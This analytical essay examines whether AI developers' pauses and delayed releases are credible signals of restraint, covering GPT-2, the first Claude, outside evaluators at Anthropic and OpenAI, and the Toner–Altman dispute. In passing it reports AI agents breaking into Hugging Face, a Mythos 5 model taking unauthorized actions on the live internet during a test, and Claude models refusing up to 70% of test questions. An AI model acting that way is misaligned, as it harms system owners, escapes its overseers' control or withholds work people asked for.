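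Even a good signal of restraint can become unreliable once people reward it. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. Rewards for pauses could similarly give a developer a reason to announce an ordinary gap between training runs as a pause. Rosenstock warns against relying on any single indicator. For a pause, that would mean looking at what the company did with its staff and chips as well as at the dates.

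### GPT-2: a cheap delay

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It said people could use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The delay cost OpenAI little money because it had no product based on GPT-2 to sell. OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers who wanted to study the model, and some of them accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The delay did draw considerable attention, including headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. A careless laboratory could have withheld the model with as little loss and received the same headlines, so the delay fails Spence's test.

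That doesn't make the delay insincere. OpenAI had already trained the model it later released, so an unfinished model or a shortage of chips is a poor explanation. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It also continued the staged release for nine months, long after the first headlines. Whatever the motive, the delay could achieve only a limited amount because others could reproduce the model. OpenAI acknowledged this from the start, and in August 2019 two recent master's graduates of Brown University produced their own version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

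OpenAI's later conduct is mixed evidence of restraint. It had slowed the release of GPT-2 but not the research behind it. The model's success persuaded sceptics inside OpenAI that language models were worth scaling up, and by 2020 the company had trained GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI also kept GPT-3's parameters private, but by then it was selling access to the model. Withholding the parameters could still prevent misuse, but it also protected revenue, so it was much weaker evidence of restraint than in 2019. The same ambiguity applies to any limited release by a company with something to sell, including Anthropic's release of Mythos in 2026.

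### The first Claude: a delay that outsiders couldn't see

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and released it in March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. That month, Anthropic said it had chosen to use the early model for safety research instead of putting it on the market. It also said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that the gap between Claude and the best public models had since narrowed.

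Imbrie and colleagues classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. In their view, Anthropic made its commitment to safety more believable by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product. They contrasted the delay with the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release appeared to set off.

What a sacrifice reveals about a company depends on what the company expected to lose when it made the decision. The opportunity Anthropic gave up looks enormous in hindsight, because ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within two months. But nobody knew its value in 2022, when few people expected a chatbot to become so popular and OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT as a "research preview".

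Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait. It was about a year old, with a small staff and no consumer product, and a rough chatbot or a lack of computing power could have caused the same delay. Publicity is a less likely motive than it was for GPT-2, because Anthropic did not publicize the delay in 2022. But this also meant that it had made no public commitment to wait, and outsiders had to take its later explanation on trust.

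In September 2026, Amodei wrote that slowing AI down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too limited to teach researchers much about alignment. If he was right, then of the two stated reasons for delaying the first Claude, trying to avoid starting a race was probably a better one than gaining extra months for safety research.

Doubts about that attempt grew in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat GPT-4 on common tests. Critics objected that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier. One investor had understood from Amodei that the company would not launch a model that meaningfully advanced it, yet in 2023 Anthropic had told potential investors that it planned to build a model far more capable than any then available. Others saw no contradiction, since a company can train the strongest model without releasing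 it. It was also debatable whether narrowly beating a year-old model was a meaningful advance.

The public record could not settle the dispute, because Anthropic had published that it did not want to accelerate capabilities but had published no rule about what it would launch. A private assurance barely constrains a company, because the people who heard it can't prove to others exactly what the company promised. Still, the release of Claude 3 showed that the 2022 delay was not part of a lasting policy of staying behind.

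### What evaluators inside the company can confirm

In both cases, the important facts were known inside the company: whether the model was ready, what its leaders expected to lose, and what they had planned before they chose to wait. Under Amodei's proposal of September 2026, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

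Testing a finished model isn't enough to verify restraint, because the test can't show how long the company held the model back. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing is also inadequate for detecting danger, which can arise during training or internal use long before release.

A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access at Anthropic by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Earlier terms were stricter. For METR's *Review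 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing.

METR's work that autumn shows how evaluators can test a company's public claims. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version expressed less certainty, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

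Evaluators could examine a claimed delay in the same way. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment was the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees. If a company says it is holding back a finished model, evaluators could use that date to estimate how long it has had one. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, which would be the direct way to learn whether they worked. For a pause in training, evaluators could check whether the company had scheduled the run before it announced the pause, whether the chips and data were ready, how it used the chips instead, and whether staff moved to safety work.

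They could also help estimate how much progress a delay sacrifices. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. If all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would lose about as much improvement as it used to make in twelve weeks, or in eight weeks at the lower factor and eighteen at the higher. The loss from a pretraining delay should be smaller, because other work continues. METR's assessment covered 12 August to 29 October, so it cannot confirm the delay that Amodei announced a month later.

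Evaluators need precise claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by developers. "We paused for safety" is too vague to check. A company could instead promise not to begin pretraining before a given date and to use the chips reserved for that run for alignment research until then.

The public may still see little of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Outsiders would need that information to tell whether a company had enough chips to train a model when it chose to wait.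 A rival might therefore learn that a pause was real but not how much the company gave up by pausing.

Motive is harder to establish than dates or chips. A company may pause for safety and also welcome the good publicity soon after a stock market debut, and no log can show what it would have done if nobody had been watching. The best evidence might be what managers told each other before they decided, but evaluators at OpenAI, which began a narrower programme in November, may not be able to publish it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, one of the four organizations involved. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

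Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to turn down the audit. METR's later disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence of independence. But a developer could still end an evaluator's access when a pause becomes too expensive, which is when outsiders would most need someone inside.

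## What happens to those who praise a competitor?

Someone who knows that a rival's restraint was real may still have reasons to keep quiet about it. The best-documented case is Helen Toner's. In October 2023, *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote with two co-authors while she was a director of OpenAI, credited Anthropic with holding back Claude. Altman reprimanded her and tried to get her off the board. A few weeks later she helped to fire him, but within days he had his job back and she had lost her seat. The case doesn't clearly show that she was punished for praising a competitor, because the paper also criticized OpenAI and she probably lost her seat for another reason.

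### The paper and the reprimand

Toner and her co-authors were writing for policymakers who need to know when to believe what governments and companies say about AI. Only one of the paper's three case studies was about companies, according to CSET. In it, they compared Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude favourably with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. They also criticized the hype around ChatGPT and the race to the bottom on safety that it might have started, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. In their account, Anthropic's delay was admirable largely because OpenAI had not waited, so they would have struggled to keep the praise and drop the criticism.

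Altman met Toner to discuss the paper and then emailed colleagues about it. Metz, Mickle and Isaac described the email in the New York Times that November. Altman said he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating the data behind the company's technology. Toner had defended it as an academic paper about how hard it is for the public to judge the intentions of AI developers. Altman felt she did not appreciate the damage, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

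Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased things better and that she had not expected readers outside academia, The Wall Street Journal reported. Some executives told her that everything about OpenAI ended up in the press.

Senior leaders, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, then discussed whether to remove Toner. Sutskever acknowledged in an October 2025 deposition that he had supported the idea at least at one point. Altman meanwhile approached other directors one at a time. According to two people familiar with the discussions, cited in *CEO of the Year 2023* (Bajekal, 2023), he falsely told one director that another wanted Toner out immediately. The second director was Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, which covered her testimony in 2026.

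Removing Toner would also have given OpenAI's employees a three-to-two majority on the board. Three of the six members, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, worked at the company, while Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora, did not. The members had argued for months about whom to appoint to the vacant seats. Willison (2023) quotes the writer Gwern, who thought Altman was using "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read" as a pretext to win this majority and then appoint directors who agreed with him.

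If Gwern is right, almost any embarrassment would have served the same purpose as praise for Anthropic. But Gwern inferred the motive from the number of votes, while Altman's email instead cites the harm to OpenAI while a regulator was investigating it. Altman may have had both motives.

### From the paper to Altman's dismissal

On 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Bajekal's sources said the dispute over the paper did not spur this decision, but was one of several incidents that convinced the four directors they could not supervise the company if they could not trust its chief executive.

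Toner said much the same under oath, in video testimony for a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission. A court in Oakland heard the case in May 2026. Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). The directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She said one starting point was when Sutskever came to her with his own worries.

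The directors' other complaints had nothing to do with Anthropic. Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Toner also denied that the board wanted to slow OpenAI's work, Fortune (2023) reported, so the firing was not an attempt to impose the restraint she had praised in Anthropic.

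The paper mattered mainly because of how Altman responded to it. The directors could check his claim about McCauley's opinion by talking to each other, and when they did, some concluded that he had misrepresented them. His attempt to punish Toner thus gave the board another reason to fire him.

Altman disputes much of this. According to The Decoder, he conceded he had been "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative, and he regarded the discussions as a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate". Bret Taylor, who chaired the board after Altman's return, said in 2024 that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the firing and cleared Altman of wrongdoing, according to *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024). At the trial, Altman told the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

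His objection to the paper is reasonable whether or not he lied about McCauley. A chief executive can fairly expect a director to raise complaints about safety in the boardroom before she publishes them, especially during an investigation. But OpenAI's board was unusual in that its directors, according to the company's website, owed their duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors". A director who took this literally could argue that telling policymakers about a rival's better practice was part of her job, although Toner herself defended the paper as scholarship.

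### What did the praise cost her?

Altman returned after nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. McCauley and Sutskever, who had written nothing in praise of Anthropic, lost their seats because they had voted to fire Altman. Toner would probably have lost hers for the same reason even if she had never written the paper.

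Because of the paper itself, she was reprimanded, apologized to the board and faced a campaign against her, which had not succeeded when the board fired Altman. This is a real penalty, but a smaller one than losing her seat. She also had less to lose than most people at OpenAI, because she had a job at Georgetown and no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's employees were about to get a chance to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and some stood to earn millions.

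### Was it the praise or the criticism?

In his email, Altman complained about both the article's criticism of OpenAI and its praise of Anthropic, but the passage about a board member's influence mentions only criticism. Sutskever's deposition suggests that the praise also caused offense. A lawyer for OpenAI asked whether he recalled Toner publishing an article that criticized the company. He said he did not remember the nature of the criticism but did remember that the article praised Anthropic. He had thought it "a strange thing for her to do" and not far from obviously inappropriate.

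Sutskever was recalling events from two years earlier, under questioning by a lawyer whose client had an interest in making Toner look bad. But Sutskever had been deeply worried about the dangers of AI, and if even he found the praise improper, colleagues who worried less about safety probably did too.

It also mattered that the rival Toner had praised was Anthropic. Its founders had left OpenAI, and three people told Metz and colleagues that some of them had tried to get the board to remove Altman before leaving, which Anthropic denies. Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good with limited resources and have long worried about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about each of these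 connections before asking about the article.

In November 2023, OpenAI's leaders worried that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists", so Toner's compliment to Anthropic could look like support for a faction. Similar praise for Google might have caused less trouble.

Later events probably made the paper look worse. After firing Altman, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive. Toner testified that she had thought this "an option worth considering", according to Lopatto's trial coverage for The Verge. The discussions came too late to explain Altman's anger in October, but they may have influenced how people at OpenAI remembered the paper.

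The regulator's role is harder to judge. The investigation concerned data, so Toner's passage, which was about the timing of releases, would have been of little use as evidence. Altman may have feared a more general loss of trust. Officials often have to rely on a company's own account of how careful it is, and they are less likely to believe that account if one of the company's directors has said in print that a competitor was more careful.

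Rivals can also use an insider's criticism. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Sutskever and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Musk owned a competing developer and was asking the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. A company that discourages its insiders from making such comparisons may be trying to keep this kind of material from competitors, not just to protect its leader's pride.

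Toner's co-authors, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, offer a rough comparison. They signed the same passage, but neither was on OpenAI's board, and Altman's reported complaint was about Toner. Outsiders had criticized OpenAI much more harshly for years, so the passage was worth a confrontation only because a director had signed it.

### Other insiders

Altman has suffered no visible consequences for speaking well of Anthropic. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness, its work on severe risks from AI, and Altman said the hire would let him "sleep better tonight". The remark complimented Scandinaro's judgement about safety, though it also reflected well on Anthropic. In September, Altman praised Amodei's promise to let in evaluators. As chief executive, Altman has no manager to reprimand him, and in both cases he was also announcing something that OpenAI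 would gain or do.

A case involving someone less senior came in July 2025, when xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing any safety tests. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had faults in their own release practices but did at least test their models for safety before release and publish the results. There is no sign that Anthropic objected to this faint praise for two competitors or to the criticism of itself. But Marks ranked Anthropic level with the companies he praised and above xAI, whereas Toner had ranked her own company below a rival.

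Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. Someone who moves to a competitor endorses it more convincingly than a paper could, and their old employer can no longer demote them for praising it. But the competitor now pays them, so their later praise is less credible.

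Some evidence also suggests that criticism could cause trouble at OpenAI even without praise for a rival. In 2023, several employees told the board they feared retaliation from Altman. One said Altman had become hostile after critical feedback and had undermined the employee on their own team. These accounts reached the public through people familiar with the board's thinking, who had reason to justify Altman's firing. If the accounts are accurate, Toner's treatment may have had as much to do with how Altman took criticism as with her praise for a rival.

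These few cases fit a narrower version of the disloyalty hypothesis. Insiders seem to risk punishment when they have no authority to speak for their company and their praise implies that it did worse. But the sample is biased, because people who decided that a compliment was too risky left nothing to report, so effective punishment would produce few examples. After Altman's return, Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, predicted that far fewer people would speak out inside their companies for fear of losing their jobs.

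### When one brand praises another

Consumers react very differently when a company itself praises a competitor. *Befriending the Enemy* (Zhou, Du and Cutright, 2022) reported seven studies of "brand-to-brand praise". The full project included nearly a dozen experiments with almost 4,000 people, according to the American Marketing Association.

In the best-known experiment, half of the participants saw an invented tweet in which the chocolate brand Kit Kat congratulated its competitor Twix on 54 years in business and admitted that Twix bars were delicious. The others saw a tweet in which Kit Kat encouraged people to start the day with a tasty treat. Eleven days later, the researchers asked everyone which sweets they had bought since. About 32% of those who had seen the compliment had bought a Kit Kat, compared with 24% of the others, according to Marketing.ie's *Why lauding rivals can pay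 dividends*. The two groups bought Twix equally often.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to warmth, meaning that people saw the brand as friendlier and more trustworthy after it complimented a competitor. If warmth is the reason, the effect should depend on who gives the compliment and whether it seems risky. In a summary for the American Marketing Association, they report that it did. For-profit brands gained more than organizations that people already thought of as caring. When the taxi app Lyft congratulated its rival Uber, opinions of Lyft improved most among sceptical consumers. But when a maker of glasses complimented a hamburger brand, people thought no better of the glasses maker, because it risked nothing by praising a company that sells something else.

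In the two-developer game, a developer lost 0.3 by praising its rival, so it had a reason to stay silent. If Kit Kat's experience carries over to AI, a developer would instead gain by giving praise, and this free-riding problem would disappear. Even a developer that was rushing would have a reason to praise a careful rival. A rival's credit would then work like an outsider's, and it could end the race if it was worth more than 1 to the developer that received it.

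The praise does not seem to have helped Twix. If customers reward only the company that gives the praise, AI developers may praise each other freely and still have no more reason to show restraint.

Findings about sweets may not apply to AI companies. Most people already know whether they like Twix, so praise from Kit Kat tells them nothing new. They know much less about which AI company tests its models carefully, so a competitor's praise might change their minds. None of the experiments by Zhou and colleagues tested praise for something that buyers could not judge for themselves.

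The participants also reported their purchases from memory, and the stakes were low. A bar of chocolate is a small purchase, and a single tweet is a brief encounter with a brand. A bank choosing an AI supplier for several years is likely to care less about warmth and more about price and reliability.

The compliment to Twix was also much milder than Toner's compliment to Anthropic, because Kit Kat did not say that Twix was better. A comparable statement would have been that Twix's factories were more hygienic than Kit Kat's, and a company that said this might appear honest but still lose customers. The experiments therefore support making generous remarks about a rival more than admitting that the rival behaved better.

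The benefit should also shrink if many managers follow Zhou and colleagues' suggestion to "capitalize on this opportunity". Praise works because it seems risky and sincere. Once consumers know that complimenting a rival sells chocolate, a compliment looks like any other advertisement. The first company to praise a competitor's restraint may therefore gain more from it than later ones.

### Why marketers advised silence

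Most earlier research advised brands not to mention competitors. *Brand-to-Brand Engagement on Social Media* (Dineva, 2024) lists three reasons: mentioning a rival can encourage people to enjoy the rival's misfortunes, cause conflict between the two brands' loyal customers, and make the brand seem insincere. But much of this research was about mockery, parody and other attacks, so it is weak evidence against praise.

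In Dineva's own research, posts in which one brand addressed another drew more engagement than ordinary posts to consumers. In an experiment, praising another brand fitted people's expectations and led to favourable reactions, while teasing one violated expectations and led to unfavourable reactions. One of the paper's examples is closer to credit for restraint than the chocolate tweet is. In 2020, customers heavily criticised the British supermarket Sainsbury's for featuring a Black family in a Christmas advertisement, and its direct competitor M&S publicly took its side. Sainsbury's had accepted a commercial risk for a principle, and M&S shared some of that risk by supporting it.

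Companies can also gain from mentioning a rival without praising it. Kilduff, a management researcher at New York University, describes a study of Twitter posts by 100 brands from 2020 to 2022, along with experiments on thousands of American consumers. Messages about a true rival, meaning a brand with a long history of direct competition, produced more engagement and more intention to buy than messages about other competitors. He presents this as an exception to the usual warnings against negative messages about competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals of this kind, so an insult might bring either company as much attention as a compliment. A company that wants attention therefore has no special reason to choose praise, unless it also wants people to trust it.

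### Loyalty and its audiences

Companies can gain customers by praising a rival, but they may punish an employee for doing it. Research on how groups treat their critics helps explain why. In a 2002 study by the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and two colleagues, Australians took criticism of Australia better when they thought it came from another Australian rather than a foreigner, and they gave the insider credit for meaning well.

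Hornsey and others found in later experiments that insiders keep this advantage only if people believe they care about the group. Insiders also lose some of it when they take their complaint to outsiders, at least among those who identify strongly with the group. Toner's paper probably weakened her advantage in both ways, because its praise for Anthropic made it easier to doubt that she was on OpenAI's side, and she had published it for officials to read. The experiments were about nationality and similar identities, not companies, and the critics in them did not praise a competitor, so they suggest but do not prove an explanation for what happened at OpenAI.

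Customers usually expect a company to promote itself, so a compliment to a competitor surprises them and makes the company seem trustworthy. An employee's colleagues, by contrast, assume that the employee is on their side, so the same compliment can only lower their opinion of that person. Colleagues also bear some of the consequences if the company loses sales or its shares fall, whereas customers can buy from either company.

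It also matters whether the speaker is authorized to speak for the company. A company that decides to praise a rival can weigh the gain in trust against the risk and choose its words. If an employee does so alone, the company bears a risk it didn't agree to, and any goodwill may go to the employee. It is therefore rational for a company to let its chief executive praise a competitor while discouraging everyone else from doing so. But outsiders most readily take a chief executive's praise for marketing, and an engineer with first-hand knowledge and nothing to sell would be more believable.

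The evidence thus suggests that colleagues and bosses punish praise for a competitor, while customers reward it. Neither the dispute at OpenAI nor the experiments on brands show how recruits or officials respond. Recruits might admire a company for admitting that a rival did well, or they might apply to the rival. Officials might trust such a company more, or they might use its candour against it, as Altman feared in 2023.

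A developer can avoid much of the penalty for praising a rival's restraint by matching it. Toner's compliment to Anthropic implied a criticism of OpenAI because the company had already released ChatGPT and could not undo the release. When Altman praised Amodei's plan for evaluators in September 2026, he promised in the same reply that OpenAI would do likewise, so his praise did not imply that OpenAI was less careful. Praise is harder for a company that has decided not to follow its rival, even though a rival that holds back alone gives up the most.

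## How have AI developers responded when a rival held back?

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models or training several times. They seldom praised each other for it. More often, the other company said nothing about the decision and later did something similar, usually for a reason that would have applied even if its rival had not held back.

A rival can give credit for the restraint, match it by holding back something comparable, criticize it as needless or insincere, or use the delay to win customers, contracts or a technical lead. Everything else counts here as silence, including a general call to slow down AI that doesn't mention what the other company did.

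| Date | What the developer did | What rivals said | What rivals did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic let each other test their models | Each praised some of the other's models and criticized others | Both published on the same day | Credit |
| July 2025 | OpenAI delayed a model that anyone would be able to download | Little or nothing | Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released one the same day | Silence |
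| April 2026 | Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to chosen partners | Altman called it "fear-based marketing" | OpenAI restricted its own cyber models | Disparagement, then matching |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI began assessing the risks of internal training and deployment | Amodei acknowledged this in November | Amodei proposed making such assessments compulsory | Credit |
| August 2026 | OpenAI paused some training and delayed its Astra model | Anthropic saw no immediate need to pause | Anthropic disclosed a partial pause of its own | Silence, perhaps matching |
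| September 2026 | Anthropic promised access to outside evaluators and urged slower progress | Altman praised the promise; Hassabis and Musk backed the call | OpenAI began a narrower evaluator programme in November | Credit, then partial matching |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training again and held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Little or nothing | Anthropic delayed a training run two months later | Silence |
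| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | OpenAI called for shared limits on the same day | OpenAI announced no new delay | Silence |

### A test arranged in advance

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and they published the results on the same day in August. Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude was good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but easier than o3 and o4-mini to persuade to break its safety rules. In a test of whether models invent facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

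These compliments were believable because each company had tested what it praised and published its criticisms too. Publishing at the same time also dealt with the free-riding problem in the two-developer game, since neither company could receive praise and then say nothing about the other. No one at either company seems to have got into trouble for praising the other, and OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba promoted the exercise in the press.

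But neither company had delayed or given up anything, apart from letting a competitor look for faults in its models. Those models were already on sale, so the praise came too late to affect a release. The goodwill was also limited, as Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that summer, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, though it kept access open for safety testing.

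On 11 July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests because it could not take the parameters back after release. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, the same day. It had almost certainly planned the launch before it heard about the delay, so the timing was bad luck for OpenAI rather than exploitation. OpenAI released its model on 5 August, along with a study in which it had deliberately trained the model to be dangerous, so it seems to have used the time for safety tests as promised. The case is still weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had already postponed the model in June to add a research advance.

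### Altman's objection to Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the general public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered Mythos to a few dozen organizations that maintain important software, including its competitor Google, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales to everybody else, but it also got a great deal of publicity, and outsiders could not tell whether it had enough chips to offer such a large model to the public.

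On a podcast later that month, Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling shelters. He also objected to the policy, suggesting that some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group. He repeated this point in August when he announced that OpenAI was delaying the release of its own model, Astra. In a post that IT之家's *OpenAI：因网络安全风险，延缓Astra模型发布* (2026) carries in Chinese translation, he wrote that confining the best models to a few people was not a good strategy, but that OpenAI needed a little more time with Astra because the model was strong in cybersecurity.

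By then, OpenAI was already restricting its own cyber models. In the weeks after the Mythos announcement, it had offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders of important systems. When Astra was nearly ready, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would get its full power. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) linked this caution to the Hugging Face incident. The public would get the rest of Astra, so OpenAI held back less than Anthropic had with Mythos.

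OpenAI had its own reasons to restrict Astra, even though it looks as if the company copied what its chief executive had mocked. It had started vetting users for its strongest cyber tools in February, two months before the Mythos announcement. Its frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, would also have required tighter controls on Astra whatever Anthropic had done. The two companies had similar models, faced the same danger and responded in similar ways.

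The episode is more informative about disparagement. Altman's mockery didn't stop OpenAI from adopting a similar practice or Anthropic from withholding models again seven months later. But it made it awkward for OpenAI to credit Anthropic for restricting a cyber model first.

### The July letter

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several developers had reasons to slow down at the same time. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.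 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

Signing the letter was much safer than publishing Toner's paper had been, because the signatories were agreeing about what governments should do and did not have to say that a competitor had behaved well. The quick endorsements also meant that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic soon no longer had to choose between the letter and their employer.

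In the two-developer game, the letter might have raised each company's estimate of *p*, the probability that its rival would hold back, because senior people at each company could see that their counterparts wanted a way to slow down. But signing required almost nothing of them, and the mechanism they requested did not yet exist, so a company could endorse the letter without slowing down.

### OpenAI's August pause

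OpenAI was the first to announce that it had slowed down. In early August it stopped some internal work on Astra and delayed the model's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). For two weeks it also paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had not taken part, and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

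OpenAI's new monitoring is probably a larger cost than the two-week pause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put its computing overhead at about 20%. Unlike a pause, monitoring costs OpenAI money for as long as it runs. This makes it an installment cost in Quek's terms, and perhaps a better sign of sincerity than the pause, which got most of the attention.

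Anthropic did not publicly praise OpenAI's pause. Mills and Sabin (2026) recalled in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that, around the time OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic argued that its own models' growing capabilities did not immediately require it to pause, provided that it followed its own safety rules. Anthropic was not attacking OpenAI, but its argument implied that a company with good enough rules would not need to pause.

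At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its work after incidents in July. In one of them, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Mills and Sabin reported that Anthropic had stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Nolan reported that these moves began in April, before the incidents.

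Anthropic announced its pause after OpenAI did, and the headline of Nolan's article, which has Anthropic following OpenAI, reflects only that order. If Anthropic suspended the riskier training soon after its July incidents, part of its pause was probably already under way when it argued that it had no immediate need for one. The argument and the pause are compatible, because the argument was about rising capabilities and the pause was a response to accidents, so it is hard to call the pause an imitation of OpenAI's.

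OpenAI's example may have influenced Anthropic's decision to disclose its pause more than the decision to pause. Anthropic did not disclose the pause for about a month, and did so only after OpenAI had shown that a company could announce one without a disaster. Nolan thought the two companies seemed to be competing to appear the most attuned to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Both were also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. If publicity is the reward, companies may announce more of their pauses without pausing more often.

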